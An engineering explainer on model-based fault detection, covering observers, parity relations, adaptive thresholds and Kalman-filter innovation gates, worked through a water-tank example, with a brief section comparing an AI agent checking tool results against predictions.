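# Model-based fault detection, and whether AI agents can check tool results the same way

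## Checking a measurement against a model

Model-based fault detection is a branch of control engineering for detecting when a sensor, an actuator or the plant itself has stopped working properly. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the plant, a computer uses the model to predict each sensor reading, and a large gap between prediction and reading raises an alarm. In their Linköping University course text, *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, Nyberg and Frisk (2020) date the first research reports to the beginning of the 1970s, with chemical plants and aerospace among the earliest applications. The method is now in ordinary use, including in production cars, and according to Nyberg and Frisk, more than half of the software that manages a car engine can be for some kind of diagnosis.

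Measurements need checking because they are a controller's only source of information about the plant, so a wrong measurement produces a wrong action even when every other part works. Suppose a water tank's controller opens and closes an inlet valve to hold the level at 1.50 m, and the level gauge develops an offset that makes it read 0.30 m too low. When the water is at 1.50 m, the controller computes a shortfall of 0.30 m that does not exist and opens the valve. If the rim of the tank is at 1.75 m, the gauge never reads above 1.45 m, so the valve stays open and the tank overflows.

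The traditional safeguard is a limit check, which raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range. It would raise no alarm here, since 1.20 m and 1.45 m are both normal levels. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, says that limit checks are simple and reliable but react only after a relatively large change, caused by either a large sudden fault or a small one that has been growing for a long time. Feedback makes faults even harder to detect this way, because the controller keeps pushing the faulty reading back towards its normal value.

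### Duplicate sensors and computed ones

The direct way to check a gauge is to install others that measure the same quantity, which engineers call hardware redundancy. If two gauges disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which gauge is at fault. With a third gauge, engineers can reject the reading that differs from the other two. Nyberg and Frisk describe triple redundancy as common practice for safety-critical components and rate it a highly reliable way to detect faults. The extra hardware costs money, takes up space and adds weight. It also makes the system more complex, which can create a need for further diagnosis.

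Analytical redundancy replaces the duplicate sensor with a computation. Nyberg and Frisk define it as having at least two different ways to determine a variable x from the observations z alone, x = f₁(z) and x = f₂(z), where only the model of the plant guarantees that the two answers agree. In the tank, the gauge measures the level directly, and the level can also be calculated from the previous reading and the flow meters on the inlet and outlet. This adds little to production costs but a good deal to development costs, because somebody has to build the model. Nyberg and Frisk expect that to take up most of the design work.

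There is also a middle ground, which *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (Beard, 1971) illustrates with gyroscopes. Three gyros at right angles measure a body's rotation. A fourth gyro mounted parallel to one of them can replace only that one. A fourth gyro tilted so that its axis has a component along all three directions can make up for the loss of any one of them. This uses the same hardware but requires more complex data processing.

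Voting and modelling also catch different faults. Voting catches a single copy that disagrees with the rest. Suppose all three level gauges hang in the same vertical pipe, and the pipe clogs while the tank is filling. The gauges freeze at the same value, so voting misses the fault. A comparison with the model would expose it within a few readings, because the flow meters show that the tank is filling. The comparison can also detect faults outside the gauge, but it is less specific about what has failed. In Nyberg and Frisk's example of a car engine, a lookup table estimates the air flow into the cylinders from manifold pressure and engine speed, and the computer compares the estimate with an air-flow sensor. A significant difference can mean that any one of the three sensors is faulty, or that air is leaking between the flow sensor and the cylinders.

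The main weakness of model-based fault detection is the model. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1985) observed in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* that every failure detection method uses relations among measured variables, openly or implicitly, and is therefore only as dependable as those relations. Nyberg and Frisk say that performance is usually limited by the model's accuracy. They add that diagnosis needs a better model than control does, because a diagnosis system operates in open loop, without feedback to compensate for the model's errors. They also hold that a model can never replace duplicate sensors in the inner control loop of an aircraft, where the system must detect a faulty sensor at once and switch to another.

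Certification is another obstacle. Hu and Seiler of the University of Minnesota explain that a design with duplicate components detects faults by direct comparison, so engineers can certify it from fault trees and the hardware's known failure rates. With analytical redundancy, the system's reliability also depends on the detection algorithm, so fault trees and hardware failure rates are no longer enough.

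### The tank in equations

Control engineers usually write the model in state-space form, with one equation for how the plant changes and another for what the sensors register:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k) + f(k)

The index k counts the time steps. The state x(k) holds the quantities that, together with the known inputs u(k), determine what the plant does next. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, and B describes how strongly each input changes it. The process noise w(k) represents changes in the plant that the model leaves out. In the second equation, y(k) holds the sensor readings, C describes how they depend on the state, and v(k) is measurement noise.

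The last term, f(k), is the sensor fault. It is zero while the sensor works and takes some other value from an unknown moment onwards. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, models the onset of a sensor bias this way, as an extra term in the output equation that starts at an unknown time and has a magnitude the engineer may or may not know. In the simplest case, such as the gauge that reads 0.30 m low, f jumps from 0 to −0.30 m and stays there. A leak would enter the first equation instead, because it affects the water and not the gauge.

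Now give the tank some numbers. Its floor area is 2 m², and the gauge delivers one reading every 10 seconds. Water flows in at 0.020 m³/s and out at 0.010 m³/s. The tank therefore gains 0.010 × 10 = 0.10 m³ between readings, and spread over 2 m² that raises the level by 0.05 m. With only one state the matrices shrink to single numbers:

| Symbol | In the tank | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x | true water level | in metres |
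| u | inflow minus outflow | 0.010 m³/s |
| A | share of the level that carries over | 1 |
| B | time step divided by floor area | 10 / 2 = 5 s/m² |
| C | metres of reading per metre of level | 1 |
| w | level change outside the model | standard deviation 0.01 m per step |
| v | gauge noise | standard deviation 0.02 m |
| f | gauge fault | 0 while the gauge works |

The process noise covers things like splashing, evaporation and small fluctuations in the flows. Both noises are normally distributed with mean zero and are independent of each other.

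### From prediction to response

In 1994, a committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control proposed defining a fault as an unpermitted deviation of at least one property or variable of the system from its acceptable behaviour. A failure is a permanent loss of the ability to perform a required function. Beard, Willsky and others of their time used "failure" for both. Dealing with a fault involves five stages, which the tank can illustrate with a level of 1.00 m at the last step.

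1. Predict. The model adds 0.05 m and gives 1.05 m for the next reading.
2. Subtract. The gauge reads 1.06 m, which leaves a residual, the measured value minus the predicted one, of 0.01 m. Had the offset of −0.30 m just set in, the gauge would have read 0.76 m and the residual would have been −0.29 m.
3. Decide. The computer compares the size of the residual with a threshold and raises an alarm if it is larger.
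4. Isolate. An alarm by itself leaves several suspects: the gauge, either flow meter, or a leak. Isolation means working out which of them is faulty.
5. Respond. The controller might drop the gauge and use an estimated level in its place, at least until somebody repairs it.

In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, Chow and Willsky (1984) divided the work into just two stages, residual generation and decision making, and argued that robustness should come from the first. If model errors barely affect the residual, the decision is easy. Observers and parity relations are two ways to generate such residuals.

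The decision needs a threshold because the residual is never exactly zero. If the level one step earlier is known exactly (a generous assumption), the tank's residual is w + v + f. Without a fault, its standard deviation is √(0.01² + 0.02²), or about 0.022 m. Nyberg and Frisk treat the decision as a statistical hypothesis test. The computer rejects the hypothesis "no fault" only when the residual, or some quantity derived from it, is too large to be consistent with that hypothesis.

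Such a test can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alarm without a fault, and a missed detection is a fault without an alarm. If the threshold for the tank is 0.06 m, noise alone will exceed it in about 0.7% of readings, which at 8,640 readings a day means about 63 false alarms daily. Raising the threshold to 0.10 m reduces false alarms to about one every two weeks, but it also lowers the chance that a single reading will detect a gauge error of 0.08 m from 81% to 19%. Changing the threshold alone reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better model, a less noisy sensor or more readings can reduce both.

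Using more readings increases a third measure, the detection delay, which is the time between the start of a fault and the alarm. Bueno, Chow and colleagues measured this delay in simulations of a simplified F-8 aircraft, described in *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, a status report on work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1975. Raising the threshold from the lowest of four settings to the highest reduced the computed probability of a false alarm from 8.2% to 0.09% per test. It also increased the delay for a small constant error in the pitch-rate sensor from zero to seven time steps in one run and nine in another. Errors at least five times as large triggered an alarm quickly at every threshold. Two runs per setting are weak evidence for the exact delays, but the theory does predict an increase.

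The right threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. Bueno and colleagues had in mind a flight controller that changes its own control logic after each alarm, so frequent false alarms would cause many unnecessary changes to a healthy aircraft. A lower threshold is more acceptable when an alarm only sends a technician to look at a gauge.

### Origins

Much of the early work came out of MIT and was meant for aircraft and spacecraft. In a 1971 thesis, Beard studied how a system could restructure itself after losing a sensor or an actuator. Beard proposed detection filters, which run a model alongside the plant and produce error signals, called residuals, that indicate where the failure is. Beard also proved that an engineer can always construct a filter that detects any single failure in the observable part of the system. Jones developed the idea in a second MIT thesis in 1973. Isermann credits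 the two of them with choosing the filter's feedback so that particular faults move the residual in a definite direction or within a definite plane. Also in 1971, Mehra and Peschon used a statistical method, testing the innovations of a Kalman filter, which are the differences between each new measurement and the filter's one-step prediction. Willsky's *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), published in *Automatica* in 1976, covered both approaches and discussed how much performance each method gains for its added complexity. In 1984, Chow and Willsky built residuals from parity relations, which are equations among measured quantities that hold when all the measurements are correct.

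### The same check on a software tool

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to outside software such as a search engine or a database. The program carries out the request and adds the answer, known as a tool result, to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step. An agent depends on tool results much as a controller depends on readings, and a wrong result can similarly lead it to make a mistake. Some faults produce an error message, but in a silent tool fault the agent receives a well-formed, plausible result that is wrong, with no error message.

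Suppose an agent has to report how many orders a shop received in September. The database tool queries a copy that stopped updating on the 20th and returns 6,100. The shop received about 9,000 orders in each of June, July and August. If the agent had predicted 9,000 before reading the result, the residual would be −2,900, and the agent would have a reason to query again before writing the report.

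An agent could try to predict what any tool should return and distrust the result when the mismatch is large, but it may lack two advantages that the tank has over the shop. The tank's prediction follows from the conservation of water, and its noise has a known standard deviation, so an engineer can calculate how often a residual of a given size will occur by chance. The shop may have had a bad September, and without knowing how much its orders vary from month to month, nobody can tell whether 2,900 is a large mismatch.

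## Computing the residual with observers and parity relations

Calculating the tank's residual of 0.01 m required knowing the previous level exactly. A real computer has only gauge and flow readings, all noisy and some possibly faulty. The two standard solutions are an observer, which keeps a running estimate of the level, and a parity relation, which combines several readings so that the level cancels out.

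### The Luenberger observer

An observer runs the model beside the plant and corrects the model's state a little with each reading. In the version named after the engineer David Luenberger, a fixed gain L sets the size of the correction. Let x̂(k) be the prediction of the state at step k, which uses only earlier readings. The computer then does three things at every step:

1. Predict the reading: ŷ(k) = C x̂(k).
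2. Compare it with the actual one: r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k).
3. Move the model one step ahead and correct it: x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k).

With L = 0.5 and the earlier prediction of 1.05 m, a healthy gauge gives a residual of 0.01 m, so the next prediction is 1.05 + 0.05 + 0.005 = 1.105 m. With the offset of −0.30 m, the residual is −0.29 m. The correction, which normally removes errors from the estimate, now adds some of the gauge's error to it and makes the next prediction 0.955 m, although the water will really be at about 1.10 m.

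The estimation error, e(k) = x(k) − x̂(k), shows how this happens. Subtracting the observer's third line from the equation of the plant gives

e(k+1) = (A − LC) e(k) + w(k) − L v(k) − L f(k)

r(k) = C e(k) + v(k) + f(k)

The known input u(k) has dropped out because it affects the plant and the model equally. Chen (1995) points out in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the University of York, that a fault detector can therefore usually ignore how the controller works. However, if the computer has only the set-point and not the signal that reaches the actuator, the controller becomes part of the model, and a controller that suppresses disturbances well may also suppress the signs of a fault.

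The matrix A − LC determines how quickly old errors shrink. They shrink to zero if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude. For the tank, A − LC is the number 1 − L, so with L = 0.5 an initial error of 0.40 m falls to 0.20 m, 0.10 m and 0.05 m over the next three steps.

The fault f(k) enters the residual directly, at full size, and enters the estimate through −L f(k). Without noise, the offset of −0.30 m produces residuals of −0.30, −0.15, −0.075 m and so on towards zero. As the residual shrinks, the estimate moves towards the faulty gauge's reading, which is 0.30 m too low.

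Nyberg and Frisk show that the feedback does not normally force the residual all the way to zero, and they derive the condition under which it does. The tank meets that condition because its pumped flows don't depend on its level, so a tank with 0.30 m less water would rise and fall exactly the same way. If a tenth of the level instead drained away at each step (A = 0.9), the tank would drain more slowly at a lower level, the gauge reading would continue to differ from the model's value, and the residual would settle at −0.05 m.

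### What the gain does

A high gain makes the estimate follow the sensor, including any sensor faults, while a low gain keeps it close to the model and its errors. The table compares three gains for the tank. The leak in the last column is an unmetered loss of 0.001 m³/s, which makes the level fall 0.005 m more per step than the model predicts.

| Gain L | Standard deviation of the fault-free residual | Residual due to a −0.30 m offset, at readings 1, 2 and 5 | Residual due to the leak, once it has settled |
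|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 m | −0.30, −0.27, −0.20 m | −0.050 m |
| 0.5 | 0.026 m | −0.30, −0.15, −0.02 m | −0.010 m |
| 1 | 0.030 m | −0.30, 0, 0 m | −0.005 m |

Changing L hardly affects the noise, but it does affect how long the offset stays visible and how far a small, steady discrepancy can build up. At L = 0.1 the leak shifts the residual by more than one and a half standard deviations, while at L = 1 the shift is too small to distinguish from the noise.

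The extreme case is L = 0, which turns the observer into a plain simulation. The offset then stays in the residual permanently, but so does any error in the starting level, and the process noise adds up. After 900 readings, or two and a half hours, the accumulated noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.30 m, as large as the fault. Chen adds that a simulation of an unstable plant is itself unstable, even when a controller keeps the real plant steady. Most designs therefore use an intermediate gain, and a Kalman filter calculates it from the sizes of the two noises.

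### Parity relations

The other approach does without an estimate. Write down the readings over a window of s + 1 steps, all in terms of the unknown state at the start of the window. Without noise or faults they are

y(k−s) = C x(k−s)

y(k−s+1) = CA x(k−s) + CB u(k−s)

y(k−s+2) = CA² x(k−s) + CAB u(k−s) + CB u(k−s+1)

and so on up to y(k). Stacked on top of each other, they form a single equation:

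Y(k) = W x(k−s) + T U(k)

Y(k) contains the readings and U(k) the inputs. W is the column of blocks C, CA, …, CAˢ, and T collects the terms that multiply the inputs. Everything here is known except x(k−s). The engineer now looks for a matrix V, other than zero, for which VW = 0. Multiplying by V removes the unknown state, and what remains has to be zero when nothing is wrong:

r(k) = V [Y(k) − T U(k)]

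With m sensors and n states, W has (s + 1)m rows and n columns. A suitable V exists whenever W has more rows than columns, so a window with s = n is always long enough. This is Chow and Willsky's construction. According to Chen, the Russian researcher Mironovski had already published essentially the same scheme in 1979, without using the word "parity".

For the tank, two readings are enough. Let h(k) be the level that the gauge shows at step k. The stacked equation then has W = (1, 1)ᵀ, because both readings contain the earlier level once, and V = (−1, 1) cancels it. With a net inflow of 0.010 m³/s, the result is

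r(k) = h(k) − h(k−1) − 0.05

The reading should rise by 0.05 m from one step to the next. The fault-free residual is w(k−1) + v(k) − v(k−1), with a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.03 m. The standard deviation was 0.022 m when the previous level was known exactly, and it is larger here because a noisy reading replaces that level. Consecutive residuals share one gauge error with opposite signs, which gives them a correlation of −0.44, so a test that combines several of them can't treat them as independent.

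When the offset of −0.30 m begins, this residual jumps to ten standard deviations for a single reading. At the next step both readings contain the offset, so it cancels. A relation with a longer window, h(k) − h(k−10) − 0.50, shows the offset for ten readings in a row, but its standard deviation is higher, at 0.042 m. The longer window also raises the effect of the leak from 0.005 m to 0.05 m.

### In what sense the two are equivalent

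With L = 1, the observer's prediction is simply the last reading plus 0.05 m, so its residual is identical to the two-reading parity relation. This is a dead-beat observer, meaning one whose error, apart from noise and faults, reaches exactly zero after a finite number of steps. Chen reports the general result for linear systems: parity relations are equivalent to dead-beat observers, and any other observer's residual is a filtered version of a dead-beat one. In the tank the filter is easy to write down:

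r_observer(k) = (1 − L) r_observer(k−1) + r_parity(k)

An observer with L = 0.1 thus adds up the parity residuals while dropping a tenth of the total at each step, which is why it amplifies a steady leak tenfold. The two methods use the same information but spread it differently over time.

The choice between observers and parity relations still matters in practice. Chen finds observers more flexible because the designer can choose the gain freely, and considers it hard to build knowledge about the noise into a parity relation. The equivalence is also a result for linear systems. Nyberg and Frisk say that for nonlinear plants there is no general and complete method for finding all residuals, and engineers have to derive relations case by case.

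### When the model is wrong

Both derivations assumed that A, B and C describe the real plant. Puig and Simani (2021) point out in *Diagnosis and Fault-tolerant Control 1* that an inaccurate model can produce a nonzero residual, just as a fault does.

Suppose equipment installed inside the tank has reduced its floor area to 1.8 m². A net inflow of 0.010 m³/s then raises the level by 0.056 m per step instead of 0.05 m. The parity residual shifts by only 0.006 m, a fifth of its standard deviation. In the observer with L = 0.1, however, the error builds up to about 0.05 m after 20 readings of steady filling. When the tank empties at the same rate, the sign reverses, and the residual looks exactly like the leak in the table.

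The example also shows that averaging the residual over time removes noise but not the effect of a model error, which lasts as long as the input that excites it. This effect also grows with the input, so a detector can work well for weeks of quiet operation and then raise false alarms during the first large manoeuvre.

Chen distinguishes active robustness, which changes the residual so that model errors affect it less, from passive robustness, which leaves the residual alone and changes how it is used to decide whether there is a fault.

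### Removing a disturbance with an unknown-input observer

The main active method applies when the engineer knows where a disturbance acts but not how large it is. The model gets an extra term:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E d(k)

The matrix E is known and describes which states the disturbance affects, and in what proportions. Its size d(k) is unknown and may change at any time. An unknown-input observer computes its estimate as x̂(k) = z(k) + H y(k), where z(k) is an internal state that the computer updates from known signals. Without noise or sensor faults, the estimation error at the next step is

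e(k+1) = (I − HC) [A x(k) + B u(k) + E d(k)] − z(k+1)

If H satisfies (I − HC)E = 0, the disturbance has no effect on the error, whatever its size. Chen proves that such an observer exists if and only if two conditions hold. First, rank(CE) = rank(E), which means that each independent disturbance has a distinct effect on the measurements. Second, any part of the remaining error that the sensors can't detect decays to zero by itself.

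Chen illustrates the method with a stirred chemical reactor. The reaction rate depends on temperature too nonlinearly for a linear model to reproduce. But the reaction changes the product concentration and the temperature in a fixed ratio of 1 to 20.758, so it doesn't affect the temperature minus 20.758 times the concentration. One of Chen's two observers computes its residual from this combination, and that observer can monitor the inlet without a model of the reaction rate.

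Removing a disturbance from the residual also makes it insensitive to any fault that acts on the plant in the same direction. The tank is the worst case. If the net flow is declared uncertain, E = 1, C = 1 and H = 1 satisfy Chen's conditions, but the estimate then equals the gauge reading and the residual is always zero. Nyberg and Frisk show that, in general, the number of independent residuals is the number of measurements minus the number of disturbances to remove, which here is 1 − 1 = 0. A second level gauge would provide one residual, but it would be the difference between the two gauges, so the engineer would be comparing duplicate sensors again, without using any knowledge of the flows.

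Chen also notes that real disturbances with a known E account for only a small part of the uncertainty in most plants. The rest comes from wrong parameters, neglected dynamics and linearisation, for which nobody knows E in advance. Much of the thesis is about approximating E for such errors, for instance in a jet engine, and the protection is then limited by the accuracy of the approximation.

### Bounds instead of exact cancellation

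Where exact cancellation is impossible or impractical, a design can limit how much disturbances affect the residual. One option is to replace the noise's standard deviation with a hard limit. If the tank's process noise never exceeds 0.03 m and its gauge noise never exceeds 0.06 m (three standard deviations each), the fault-free parity residual always lies within 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.15 m of zero. An alarm that triggers only beyond 0.15 m is never false as long as these limits hold. But noise can hide up to 0.15 m of an offset's effect, so only an offset of more than 0.30 m is certain to trigger the alarm when the offset begins.

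A related approach bounds the worst-case estimation error. *A Robust Fault Detection Filter for Linear Time-Varying System with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Zhang, Nie and Yin, 2025) uses an H∞ filter, which keeps the total squared estimation error below 1/α times the total squared noise and starting error, each suitably weighted, where the designer chooses α. At α = 0, the filter is an ordinary Kalman filter and has no such guarantee. Raising α gives the model less weight and the reading more, so in the table's terms it raises the gain.

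Zhang and colleagues compared the two filters on a simulated system with two states and one sensor, in which a fault gave the state a single push. A push of 0.6 was almost invisible in the Kalman filter's residual but stood out in the H∞ filter's. The paper shows plots for only this system and gives no false-alarm rates. The simulated process noise was a running sum of normally distributed terms. Such a sum is itself normally distributed but strongly correlated over time, so the test concerns correlated noise more than the non-Gaussian noise in the paper's title. A sudden push also suits a high gain, which would make a lasting sensor offset in the tank fade from the residual sooner.

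### Thresholds that follow the model's reliability

The passive remedy is a threshold that widens when the model is less reliable. Suppose the engineer knows the tank's floor area only to within 10%. The factor B = 5 s/m² can then be wrong by up to 0.56, and the error in the predicted rise is at most 0.56 times the net flow. A threshold of three standard deviations plus this margin is

threshold(k) = 0.09 + 0.56 |u(k−1)|

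The adaptive threshold is 0.09 m when the flows balance and 0.12 m when the net flow reaches 0.060 m³/s. A fixed threshold would have to stay at 0.12 m to cover the same range. When the flows balance, an offset of 0.10 m has a 63% chance of triggering an alarm as it sets in with the adaptive threshold, compared with 22% with the fixed one.

Chen gives the general rule for linear systems. If the model's error is at most δ at every frequency, the threshold is δ times the known input, passed through the same filter that shapes the residual. Others have used simpler rules of thumb that link the threshold to control activity. Chen hesitates to call any of these methods robust, because they don't shrink the fault-free residual. The threshold rises during a large manoeuvre, so a small fault that starts then goes unnoticed. The adaptive threshold reduces sensitivity where the model is weakest, rather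 than everywhere as a fixed threshold does.

### Faults that no residual can reveal

Nyberg and Frisk call a fault detectable if it can produce observations that are inconsistent with the fault-free model. If every observation under the fault could also have come from a healthy plant, no residual can reveal it, whatever the gain or threshold. Without the tank's outflow meter, for example, a leak is undetectable because a healthy tank with a larger outflow would give the same readings.

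Detectability requires only that a fault leave some trace in the residual, even a temporary one. Chen therefore defines a stricter property, strong detectability, which holds if a constant fault keeps the residual away from zero. In a simulation of an inverted pendulum, Chen applied the same fault to each of three sensors. For two of them, the residual followed the shape of the fault. For the other sensor, the residual returned to zero after a short transient even though the fault was still present, and no choice of gain in a full-order observer could change that.

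The gauge offset in the tank behaves the same way. It is detectable when it appears, when it changes and when somebody repairs it. A gauge that has read 0.30 m too low since it was installed gives the same readings as a correct gauge in a tank with less water, at least until the tank runs empty and the gauge shows −0.30 m. The evidence for the first alarm soon disappears, so the alarm system has to store that alarm.

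Chen found that a slow filter after the residual restored a usable response in the pendulum. In the tank, a filter that discards 1% of its total at each reading has the same effect as an observer with L = 0.01. Half of the offset's effect remains after 69 readings, or eleven and a half minutes. But the standard deviation rises to 0.074 m, and errors in the model build up for much longer. An independent measurement of the level, even an occasional one with a dipstick, would solve the problem.

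### Learning the relation from data

All these designs require someone to build a model. An alternative is to derive the relation from recordings of normal operation. Chen recommended this in 1995 as less work than physical modelling, but warned that an inaccurate fit degrades detection and that a pure input-output model makes faults harder to locate. Li, Ding and colleagues write in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) that data-driven methods, particularly machine learning, now dominate research on fault detection.

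Li and colleagues build on the fundamental lemma, a theorem that Willems and colleagues published in 2005. They cut a fault-free recording of a linear system into overlapping windows of equal length and make each window a column of a matrix. If the input varied enough during the recording, every window that the healthy system can produce is a weighted sum of these columns, so they don't need to know A, B or C. To check a new window, they find the closest weighted sum of the columns and subtract it from the window. The difference is the residual.

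For the tank, each window contains only three numbers, the net flow and the level readings before and after. Two noise-free windows, (0.010, 1.00, 1.05) and (0.020, 1.05, 1.15), determine the plane through the origin h(k) − h(k−1) − 5u(k−1) = 0, which is the parity relation again. The factor 5 comes from the data, so with a floor area of 1.8 m² the procedure would have found 5.56 and avoided the model error. But if the level had stayed at 1.50 m with balanced flows throughout the recording, all windows would be identical and the data could not determine the factor.

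If the data contain enough noisy windows, the columns fill the whole space instead of lying in a plane. Every new window then fits perfectly and leaves no residual. Li and colleagues therefore use a singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions in the data by how much the recording varies along them. They treat the directions with large variation as the system's normal behaviour and generate the residual from those with little variation. They know of only one earlier detection method based on the fundamental lemma, published by Markovsky and colleagues, also in 2026. That method uses a data set that represents only the nominal behaviour.

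This method relies on assumptions about the recorded data rather than about a model. The theory covers linear plants whose behaviour doesn't change over time, and the data must come from fault-free operation. If the tank already had an unmetered leak proportional to the inflow when its data were recorded, the learned relation includes the leak, and the residual stays near zero as long as the leak continues unchanged.

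## Rejecting measurements with Kalman-filter innovation gates

A residual of 0.10 m can be a sign of a fault or just ordinary noise, depending on how reliable the prediction is. After ten minutes without a gauge reading, for instance, the predicted level is less certain than usual, so larger residuals are normal. A Kalman filter is an observer that, unlike one with a fixed gain, calculates the variance of its prediction error at every step. It uses that variance to set the gain and to determine how large its residual, called the innovation, can get without a fault.

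### Prediction and update

The engineer must supply two covariance matrices, Q for the process noise w and R for the measurement noise v. A covariance matrix has the variance of each quantity on its diagonal and the covariances between quantities elsewhere. For the tank, both are single numbers, Q = (0.01 m)² = 0.0001 m² and R = (0.02 m)² = 0.0004 m².

As before, x̂(k) is the prediction of the state from earlier readings. P(k) is the covariance of its error. When the reading y(k) arrives, the filter updates both:

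ν(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

S(k) = C P(k) Cᵀ + R

K(k) = P(k) Cᵀ S(k)⁻¹

x̂⁺(k) = x̂(k) + K(k) ν(k)

P⁺(k) = (I − K(k) C) P(k)

The plus sign marks values that include the new reading. The filter then predicts the next step:

x̂(k+1) = A x̂⁺(k) + B u(k)

P(k+1) = A P⁺(k) Aᵀ + Q

The innovation covariance S includes both the uncertainty of the prediction and the noise of the sensor, since either can make a correct reading differ from its prediction. With a single state that the sensor measures directly, the gain K is P/(P + R). It is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the sensor, and close to 0 when the sensor is much noisier than the prediction. The prediction and update together form a Luenberger observer with L = AK, except that the gain now follows from Q and R.

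The equations for P don't use the readings, so P is the uncertainty the prediction would have if the model and both noise covariances were right. Most problems with gates arise because a mistake in any of these doesn't show up in P.

### The tank in steady state

Suppose the filter starts with a rough guess of the level, with a standard deviation of 0.20 m. The first reading then has a gain of 0.99, so it almost completely replaces the guess. The next gains are 0.55, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.40, and from the sixth reading onwards the gain stays at 0.39. By then each reading removes as much variance as each prediction step adds, so P² = Q(P + R).

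| Quantity | Formula for the tank | Steady value |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction variance P | ½ [Q + √(Q² + 4QR)] | 0.000256 m² |
| Innovation variance S | P + R | 0.000656 m² |
| Gain K | P / S | 0.39 |
| Standard deviation of the innovation | √S | 0.0256 m |
| Standard deviation of the updated estimate | √(KR) | 0.0125 m |

The updated estimate is more accurate than the gauge, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 m. No other constant gain would make the fault-free innovations smaller on average.

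### The gate

To judge an innovation, the filter compares it with its covariance. It computes the normalised square

d²(k) = ν(k)ᵀ S(k)⁻¹ ν(k)

which for a single measured quantity is simply (ν/√S)². If the model is linear and correct, and the noises are normally distributed with the stated covariances, d² follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measured quantities. A gate is a limit γ on d². When d² exceeds γ, the filter rejects the reading and skips the update. Because the distribution is known, the engineer can choose a false-alarm rate and look up the limit.

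| False-alarm rate per reading | γ for one quantity | γ for two quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| 1% | 6.63 | 9.21 |
| 0.27% | 9.00 | 11.83 |
| 0.00006% | 25.0 | 28.7 |

When a gate tests one quantity, its width in standard deviations is the square root of γ, so γ = 9 is a three-sigma gate. With two quantities, the false-alarm rate at the same limit rises to 1.1%, because d² then sums two sources of noise.

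The tank's three-sigma gate is 3 × 0.0256 = 0.077 m. With a prediction of 1.05 m and a reading of 1.06 m, d² is 0.15, and the filter moves its estimate to 1.054 m. A gauge with an offset of −0.30 m would read 0.76 m, which gives d² = 128. The filter rejects that reading and keeps its estimate at 1.05 m. Without a gate, the estimate would drop to 0.94 m. A false-alarm rate of 0.27% means about 23 false rejections a day, and after each one the filter relies on its prediction for ten seconds. A five-sigma gate, at 0.128 m, would reject a good reading about once in 200 days. Either gate mainly catches sudden, large errors. Detecting small or slow ones requires tests that combine evidence from many readings.

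With several sensors, the off-diagonal entries of S matter too. Suppose the tank has two identical gauges. The prediction variance is then 0.0002 m². Each innovation has a variance of 0.0006 m², and the two have a covariance of 0.0002 m² because an error in the predicted level shifts both in the same direction. If both gauges read 0.05 m above the prediction, d² is 6.25 and the pair passes a gate at 11.83. If one reads 0.05 m above and the other 0.05 m below, d² is 12.5 and the filter rejects the pair. Two separate three-sigma gates would have accepted both pairs, because each innovation is only two standard deviations from zero.

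A gate can only test whether a reading fits the model, and an attacker who knows the plant can produce false readings that fit. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that several known attacks evade a chi-square detector this way. In a replay attack on the tank, an intruder would record the gauge and the flow meters while the level is steady, then send the recording to the controller while opening the outlet valve. The innovations would stay normal as the tank drained. The paper proposes a second detector at the plant, which checks the incoming commands against a model of the controller.

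### What follows a rejection

When the filter rejects a reading, it uses the prediction and its variance as the new estimate and variance. The tank's filter then runs on the flow meters alone. Each step adds Q = 0.0001 m² to the variance, and no update reduces it, so the gate widens.

| Consecutive rejections | Prediction variance | Three-sigma gate | Gain for the next accepted reading |
|---|---|---|---|
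| 0 | 0.000256 m² | 0.077 m | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.000356 m² | 0.082 m | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.001256 m² | 0.122 m | 0.76 |
| 94 | 0.009656 m² | 0.301 m | 0.96 |

Widening the gate is correct if the gauge has recovered, because the prediction is less certain after a long gap. But it also eventually lets a lasting fault through. Without noise, the filter rejects 94 readings with an offset of −0.30 m over almost 16 minutes, then accepts the next one with a gain of 0.96, which lowers the estimate by 0.29 m in one step. With noise, a faulty reading usually passes sooner. The gate only delays the error, so somebody has to repair or replace the gauge before a faulty reading passes.

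### Lock-out

Suppose the technician repairs the gauge an hour later, well after the filter has adopted the faulty level. The gauge's correct readings are now 0.30 m above the prediction, and the filter rejects them for up to another 16 minutes. This is called lock-out, in which a wrong estimate causes the gate to reject the readings that would correct it.

In this example, the widening gate eventually ends the lock-out, but a lock-out may never end if the estimate's error grows faster than the gate. Suppose the inlet meter starts to read 0.004 m³/s too high, so the model adds 0.02 m too much at every step. While the filter accepts the gauge's readings, its corrections limit the error, and the innovation settles around −0.02/0.39 = −0.051 m. This is two standard deviations from zero, so noise pushes about one reading in six past the gate.

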